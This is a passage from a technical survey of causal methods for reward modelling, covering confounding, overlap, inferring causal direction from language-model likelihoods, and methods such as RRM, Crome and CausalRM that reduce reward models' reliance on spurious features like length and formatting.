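Giving the reward model popularity as an input helped when popularity was unrelated to sentiment but did little when the two were linked. It should have worked in both cases, since a model that learned the equation exactly would estimate the effect of sentiment correctly once popularity was fixed, but the model didn't learn to separate the two effects. In a later version of *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, the method scored over 16% higher in the linked case than baselines that included ODIN, which trains a reward model to ignore a known spurious feature.

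These results depend on popularity being a confounder. The same equations could also describe a case where gloomy headlines cause the popularity. Popularity would then be part of the headline's effect, the true effect of a unit of positive sentiment would be −0.05, and DeconfoundLM would train the generator to write headlines that slightly reduce engagement. Loghmani recognises a similar ambiguity in the Upworthy data. Click rates may change from month to month because the audience changes or because new editors write better headlines, and subtracting the month's effect would be a mistake in the second case.

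### Overlap between the texts compared

Comparing two headlines for the same story avoids some of these problems, because the story's popularity affects both. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar analyse such comparisons in terms of *potential outcomes*. Every prompt and pair of responses has a label that a rater would give if shown that pair, but the data contain labels only for the pairs that raters saw. Learning the missing labels requires assuming that nothing unrecorded influenced both which pair a rater saw and which response the rater preferred. It also requires *overlap*, the positivity condition applied to the features that determine the preference.

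The Bradley–Terry model shows what goes wrong without overlap. Suppose a response's score is $w_1$ times its truthfulness plus $w_2$ times how well it follows instructions. If two responses differ by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ on these features, the probability of preferring the first is

$$\sigma(w_1 \Delta_1 + w_2 \Delta_2)$$

If the more truthful response in every training pair is also better at following instructions by the same amount, then $\Delta_1 = \Delta_2$ and the labels depend on the weights only through $w_1 + w_2$. The weights $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 3)$ and $(3, 1)$ therefore fit the labels equally well. But if the first response in a new pair is one unit more truthful and one unit worse at following instructions, the probability that it is preferred is 12% under the first set of weights and 88% under the second. More training pairs of the same kind would not show which set is right.

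When the correlation $\rho$ between the two differences is imperfect, more data help, but many more comparisons may be needed. In an ordinary linear regression, estimating the two weights separately to the same precision takes $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many comparisons as with uncorrelated features. That is 1.6 times for a correlation of 0.6 and 5.3 times for 0.9. It may therefore be worth choosing pairs for labelling in which a truthful response ignores an instruction, or one that follows it contains an error.

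Overlap can also appear to fail when it hasn't. Many methods adjust for a text by estimating how likely each action was given that text. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) points out that irrelevant words can push these estimates towards 0 or 1, even when both actions were quite likely for that kind of case. Under inverse-probability weighting, an action with a true probability of 0.5 should get a weight of 2, but an estimate of 0.01 would give it a weight of 100. The paper's remedy is to keep only a small part of the text that contains the confounding information.

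### Which event sequence is the cause?

So far, people have supplied the direction of every arrow. Prasad, Obeid Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models*, try to infer one from likelihoods. They consider two sequences of events, such as alarms from two parts of a telephone network during a single outage, and assume that one of the underlying processes directly causes the other. For each direction they compute

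$$S_{X \to Y} = -\log p(X) - \log p(Y \mid X)$$

and choose the direction with the lower score. The probabilities come from a pretrained language model without any finetuning.

With exact probabilities, this rule could never distinguish the two causal directions, because both orders give the same joint probability. If *X* has a probability of 0.1 and *Y* has a probability of 0.5 given *X*, both occur with a probability of 0.05. If *Y* has a probability of 0.2 overall, then *X* must have a probability of 0.25 given *Y*, and the product is again 0.05. Prasad and colleagues say that their score doesn't represent an ordinary joint probability, and that generation is more probable in the true causal direction. The language model scores two different strings, one with *X* first and one with *Y* first, and its probabilities for them may be inconsistent. Experiments are needed to test whether this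 inconsistency indicates the cause.

The raw scores depend heavily on which symbols represent the events, so the method replaces the symbols with random letters and digits 1,111 times and averages the scores. It also writes each sequence twice in a row so that the model can learn the pattern from the first copy.

For the main test, a random machine generated each cause and another random machine converted it into the effect. Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, identified the cause this often:

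| Events per sequence | Each sequence once | Each sequence twice |
|---|---|---|
| 16–41 | 58.6% | 78.9% |
| 32–83 | 51.5% | 93.2% |
| 128–166 | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| 256–332 | 95.7% | 96.7% |

With the original symbols and no repetition, accuracy was below 50%, and 37.5% for one range of lengths. Models with up to 70 billion parameters did no better than guessing when asked for the answer directly. GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, averaged 77% with the full method.

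Prasad and colleagues then tested the method on 49 pairs of measurements with known causes from four computer systems, turning each measurement into a sequence of changes between low, medium and high. The method was right on about 35 pairs (71%). Its accuracy ranged from 61% on a system that takes in messages to 78% on antivirus activity. Three standard methods that used the full numerical measurements never exceeded 57% on any system. This is encouraging, but many pairs share measurements, so they amount to fewer than 49 independent tests.

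The conversion may partly explain the lower accuracy, since it can create false events and hide real ones. The artificial effects were also exact functions of their causes, while real effects usually depend on other things too. If a third process drives both sequences, or they are unrelated, the rule still returns one of them as the cause.

### The same likelihoods with two causal graphs

The 1,000 records of patches and rewrites show why likelihoods alone can't settle what an action causes. Suppose "easy" and "hard" describe the state of the code after the engineers start work, so that patching tends to make the rest of the job easy. The causal order is now action, difficulty, outcome. A language model trained on strings in this order fits the same records exactly as well, because

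$$p(\text{difficulty})\,p(\text{action} \mid \text{difficulty}) = p(\text{action})\,p(\text{difficulty} \mid \text{action})$$

To estimate the effect of patching, we would now insert "patch" first and let the model write the difficulty. It would write "easy" 90% of the time, so the estimated success rate would equal the observed rate of 0.74, compared with 0.36 for rewriting. Under the first graph, rewriting is better, with a success rate of 0.6 compared with 0.5 for patching. The records and their likelihoods are the same under both graphs, so we can choose between them only if we know when and how the difficulty arose.

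*Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) presents a way to create test data. A user draws a graph, and any language model can fill in each variable based on the variables that the graph lists as its causes. When the researchers gave GPT-2 two different graphs, the data it produced followed the graph it was given in each case.

The four methods combine likelihoods or predictions with human assumptions in different ways:

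| Method | What the language model estimates | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Im and colleagues | How common each confounder is, and the outcome for each confounder and action | The causal order, and the claim that no confounder is missing |
| Lin and colleagues | The probability of each text and, in the doubly robust version, the expected response | How texts reached readers, and the claim that nothing unrecorded affected both |
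| Loghmani | The outcome for each text once the confounder's effect is gone | The confounder, the instrument, and the claim that the effects add up |
| Prasad and colleagues | How predictable each sequence is, alone and after the other | The claim that one directly causes the other, and the rule that the lower score shows the direction |

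## Which features of a text reward models respond to

A text's effect on a reward model's score is easier to measure than its effect on readers, which requires an experiment or strong assumptions. Anyone who has the model can change only one part of the text and score it again. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) does this for the question "What is the capital of Italy?" with a scorer based on Qwen3-32B. The answer "Rome" gets the highest score. Adding either the true phrase "also known as The Eternal City" or a false nickname lowers the score. This scorer evidently responds to brevity as well as accuracy.

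Such tests can show that a scorer has learned a *spurious feature*, a property that correlates with good outcomes in the training data but doesn't cause them. Best-of-n would then favour candidates with that property, and an ensemble wouldn't help if all its members had learned it.

### Rewrites that change too much

Changing a feature such as tone or level of detail means rewriting the whole text. Researchers usually have a language model do this, but it tends to change other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show this with film reviews. They added typos to reviews that start with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make each one start with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. The scores alone would suggest that changing the first letter added two points, although it should make no difference.

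Their remedy is to rewrite the text twice. When GPT-4o put the vowel back, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer:

$$R(\text{second rewrite}) - R(\text{first rewrite}) = -5.6 - (-5.6) = 0$$

The average of this difference over many texts is a valid estimate if the unintended changes are equally likely in both directions of rewriting, and if their effect on the score adds to the feature's effect without interacting with it.

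When Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than the difference in average score between long and short responses. They suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of such simple comparisons. Long responses often contain more useful information, so a reward model can prefer them without responding to length itself. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between length and score on RewardBench 2, a set of test questions for reward models, but these could also reflect either length itself or the useful information in longer responses.

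Length is also a hard case for double rewriting. Lengthening a text tends to add facts and shortening it tends to remove them, so the unintended changes depend on the direction of the rewrite. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) likewise compares pairs of rewrites, made with instructions to change the length but keep the content, so its results depend on how well the rewriter followed those instructions.

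### Scoring solutions without the question

Deleting part of the input avoids the need for a rewriter. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested four reward models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems. Three of the models score each step of a solution, and the researchers used the score of the last step. The fourth scores only the outcome. They made six changes to the input:

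- remove the question
- remove the first half of the solution's steps
- remove the second half
- remove all the steps and leave only the final answer
- replace the question with one from another problem
- replace the numbers in the question with random ones

The smallest model scored 32 solutions to each question before and after each change. Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Of the four removals, the one that left only the final answer changed them most. Altering the numbers in the question affected the scores more than replacing the whole question, especially on GSM8K.

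They then used the altered inputs for best-of-n. The table gives the share of problems solved, averaged over four sets of maths problems. A 7-billion-parameter maths model generated the candidates for the two Skywork scorers, and a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model generated them for the two Llama scorers.

| Scorer | Single answer | Full input | No question | No first half | No second half | Wrong question |
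|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion, best of 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.5% | 64.6% | 65.4% |
| Skywork, 7 billion, best of 16 | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 65.5% | 64.5% |
| Llama outcome model, 8 billion, best of 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.6% | 24.0% |
| Llama process model, 8 billion, best of 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 29.7% | 23.2% |

The last two figures for the larger Skywork model are averages calculated from the paper's results on the four sets, because the paper's printed averages (64.5% and 64.7%) don't match those results.

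Removing the question reduced the smallest scorer's gain from selection by only 0.4 percentage points, but that gain was only 2.1 points. The Llama outcome model lost 3.0 points of its 10.4-point gain. Differences of a few tenths of a point are also within the noise. With eight candidates, for example, the smallest scorer did better on MATH without the question (86.4%) than with it (84.6%).

### Consistency and correctness

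Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is coherent rather than whether it answers the question correctly, but their results are also consistent with a less worrying explanation.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that any part of a score that depends only on the prompt can't affect best-of-n selection, because all the candidates answer the same prompt. If a scorer lowers every solution's score by 0.2 because the problem is hard, removing that reduction doesn't change which solution is selected.

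Solutions also tend to restate the question. When it is missing, the best possible score is an average over the questions that the solution *y* might be answering:

$$p(\text{correct} \mid y) = \sum_x p(x \mid y)\; p(\text{correct} \mid x, y)$$

A solution that begins "The 3 German Shepherds eat 15 kilograms a day" leaves little doubt about which *x* to use, and an arithmetic mistake in the next line is just as visible without the question. The question matters more when a solution misreads it. Candidate C in the kennel problem counted one dog of each breed, and its working looks correct without the question. Xu and colleagues didn't separate these types of error. Doing so would have shown more clearly what their scorers used the question for.

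The results with a question from another problem also suggest that most of the scorers used the question. Every candidate is wrong for that question, so a perfect scorer would rate them all near zero and choose more or less at random. Three of the four scorers did fall to about the level of a single answer. The smallest Skywork model kept about half of its gain, so it seems to have scored the solutions largely without using the question.

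A correct solution becomes wrong when the numbers in the question change, so its score should fall. Xu and colleagues measured only the size of the score changes, not their direction, so their results don't show whether the scores of correct solutions fell. It would also help to know how much scores change when only the wording of the question changes. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski include this control in their tests, scoring each response with three paraphrases of its prompt as well as with wrong prompts.

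A more direct test is to edit only the final answer. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with 700 correct and 700 incorrect maths solutions in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Replacing a right answer with a wrong one lowered an ordinary reward model's score in 65.0% of cases. The new answer also contradicts the working, so the inconsistency could explain the drop. But putting the right answer at the end of an incorrect solution raised the score in 63.7% of cases, even though that answer usually wouldn't follow from the working either. A reward model that checked only internal consistency should tend to lower the score there. In both tests, the score failed to move in the right direction in over a third of cases, so the model was far from reliable at checking answers.

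### Why preference data can't settle it

An input test can show that a scorer responds to length, but the cause often lies in the training data. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, explain this with a causal graph. Let *X* be the prompt, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ two responses, and *C* the annotator's choice between them. *S* measures how much better one response meets the needs of the prompt. *A* stands for differences that have nothing to do with the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. The arrows are

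$$(X, Y_1, Y_2) \to S \to C \qquad \text{and} \qquad (Y_1, Y_2) \to A \overset{?}{\to} C$$

The uncertain arrow represents the possibility that annotators chose a response partly for its length or format. If better responses were always longer, the data couldn't show whether length influenced their choices. This is the same overlap problem as with truthfulness and instruction-following.

Training can favor a shortcut even when the correlation is weaker. The longer response was preferred in about 60% of the 700,000 preference pairs that Liu and colleagues used, so a program that only counted tokens would get that share right.

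Some methods remove the effect of a feature specified in advance. ODIN, for instance, learns separate scores for length and quality, then drops the length score. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists many other biases in leading reward models, including preferences for overconfident answers, agreement with the user and redundant whitespace. It argues that correcting one bias redirects optimisation towards the others. The next three methods therefore try to work without a predefined list of spurious features.

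### Recombining prompts and responses

Liu and colleagues' method, also called RRM (for "robust reward model"), creates new training pairs from existing ones:

1. For each prompt, take its own preferred and rejected responses, plus the two responses to each of two other prompts chosen at random.
2. Pair each of the prompt's own responses with each of the four others, and label the prompt's own response as the winner. This gives eight pairs.
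3. Pair the four other responses with each other and label them as ties. This gives six pairs.
4. Score a random half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model. Keep those where its predicted probability is off by at least 0.2, and add them to the original data.
5. Train a new reward model on the combined set of 2.4 million pairs.

In the new pairs, a long or neatly formatted response has no advantage unless it answers the prompt. The method assumes that a rejected response is an acceptable answer to its own prompt. It also treats everything that doesn't depend on the prompt as irrelevant, which is questionable because clear writing improves a response to any prompt. Liu and colleagues prove that training on the new pairs removes the arrow from *A* to *C*, but this seems too strong for real training, since the data still includes the original pairs, which favor longer responses.

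Adding the new pairs to the finetuning data for Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter model, raised its average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. RewardBench consists of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Accuracy rose most in the hard chat category, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell in reasoning from 94.6% to 90.6%. Someone selecting maths solutions or code might therefore do better with the model finetuned without the new pairs.

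Selection did improve for chat. The next table shows how often an automated judge preferred the selected response to one from GPT-4, before and after a statistical correction for length.

| Scorer | Candidates | Win rate | Corrected for length | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 50.1% | 36.9% | 3,072 |
| RRM | 8 | 53.2% | 47.7% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | 64 | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
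| RRM | 64 | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |

Much of this improvement probably comes from removing the effect of length. When Liu and colleagues trained a generator with DPO on each scorer's judgements, the corrected win rate was 33.5% with the ordinary scorer, 48.3% with ODIN and 52.5% with RRM. ODIN, which corrects only for length, achieved over three quarters of RRM's gain.

They also planted a spurious feature by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the preferred responses in the training data, then in front of 5% to 50% of the candidates. Best-of-n picked candidates with the phrase less often with RRM than with the ordinary model.

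### Changing one quality at a time

RRM's new pairs teach a scorer to ignore features that don't depend on the prompt, but mostly with easy comparisons between a relevant response and an irrelevant one. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add harder comparisons. Their method, Crome, uses a large language model to make the changes:

1. Ask the model which qualities determine how good an answer to the question is, such as factual accuracy or relevance.
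2. Have it rewrite a weak answer to improve one of these qualities, and label the rewrite as the winner. Have it rewrite a good answer to worsen one quality, and label the original as the winner.
3. Take pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, attach them to an unrelated question, and label them as ties.
4. Keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, then train on these and the original data.

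For a tie between answers whose scores differ by $\Delta$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

which is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2. The ties correct a side effect of the rewrites. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, and a scorer could learn from the second step that longer is better. When the same two answers are attached to an unrelated question, neither deserves to win, so preferring the longer one increases the loss.

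Srivastava and colleagues also tried making ties from paraphrases, but a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, as happened with the rewrites that corrected typos. Ties made with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, while rewriting the worse answer until its content matched the better one's worked best on a test with altered wording.

All the scorers in the following comparison came from Gemma-2-9b-it and the same original preference data:

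| Scorer | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 81.2% |
| RRM | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 82.5% |
| Crome | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 87.8% |

Crome also had the best average with two other base models, although RRM did better on hard chat in three of six comparisons. Reward models can raise their benchmark accuracy by relying on surface features. *UNMASK* (2026) found that in one category of RewardBench 2, length and formatting correlated with the labels, and that in the safety category, certain apologetic refusals always had the same label. The original RewardBench may have similar patterns, so evidence from selecting sequences is more convincing.

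Crome also improved best-of-n selection. GPT-4 compared the responses that Crome and RRM each selected for the RewardBench prompts. With four candidates, Crome won 28.0% of the comparisons, lost 14.1% and tied the rest. With 32 candidates, it won 45.5% and lost 22.0%. Crome won about two thirds of the decided comparisons in both cases, so its lead grew only because there were fewer ties. It also picked correct GSM8K solutions more often than either of the other scorers, and picked fewer harmful responses to harmful requests.

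Crome needs a language model that can identify which qualities matter and change them one at a time, though it doesn't need the spurious features to be identified. Some of the improvement may come from knowledge passed on by that model, which was Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments. When a smaller open model replaced it, Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. Srivastava and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes that improving a real quality has no effect on spurious features, yet they justify using unrelated questions partly by saying that it does. The method also seems harder to apply to research plans, because the qualities that make a plan succeed are what the scorer is supposed to learn.

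### Splitting the representation

Yang and colleagues' method, CausalRM, changes the scorer instead of the data. It splits the model's internal representation of a prompt and response into a "causal" part with 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part with 512. Several components then train together:

- A reward head predicts preferences from the causal part alone, using the Bradley–Terry loss.
- An *adversary* tries to predict preferences from the non-causal part. Training reverses the adversary's signal before it reaches the rest of the model, which therefore learns to make the adversary fail.
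- A decoder tries to rebuild the original representation from both parts, so that the split doesn't throw away too much.
- A penalty on each part limits how much information it can hold.

Training doesn't guarantee that the two parts are causal and non-causal, as their names suggest. If longer responses are usually preferred in the training data, length helps to predict preferences. The adversary then pushes length out of the non-causal part, but nothing in the loss keeps it out of the causal part. The penalty may remove weakly predictive features, but it doesn't distinguish features that cause preferences from those that only correlate with them.

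Yang and colleagues prove that a learned representation can recover the features that cause the reward. The proof requires data from several environments in which the spurious features vary while the causes of the reward stay the same. It also requires the representation to have the same distribution in every environment, but the training procedure has no step that compares environments.

The test results are better than this objection would suggest. Yang and colleagues put a stock phrase in front of 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected responses in their dialogue training data, then in front of 30% of all test responses. The planted phrase cut an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points, to 59.2%, and CausalRM's by 1.7 points, to 70.6%. CausalRM got 67.3% without the adversary and 46.0% with neither information penalty. The penalties therefore seem to matter most, although removing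 them also hurt performance badly on maths data with no planted phrase.

CausalRM also responded more reliably to the edited final answers. Its score fell in 86.1% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, and rose in 86.6% of those where a wrong answer became right.

The evidence on length is weaker. CausalRM's average score hardly varied between short and long maths solutions, but the comparison didn't use short and long versions of the same solution. Longer solutions may belong to harder problems, and the zero point of a Bradley–Terry model's scores can differ between problems.

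On ordinary preference pairs, accuracy rose modestly, from 67.9% to 70.1% on maths problems like those in training and from 83.0% to 85.6% on other maths sets. When the scorers were used in reinforcement learning, the generator trained with CausalRM got 74.0% of final answers right on problems like those in training, compared with 67.8% for the ordinary reward model and 72.5% for Nath and colleagues' goal-based one. Yang and colleagues didn't test best-of-n, so it is unclear whether CausalRM would choose better from a fixed pool of candidates.
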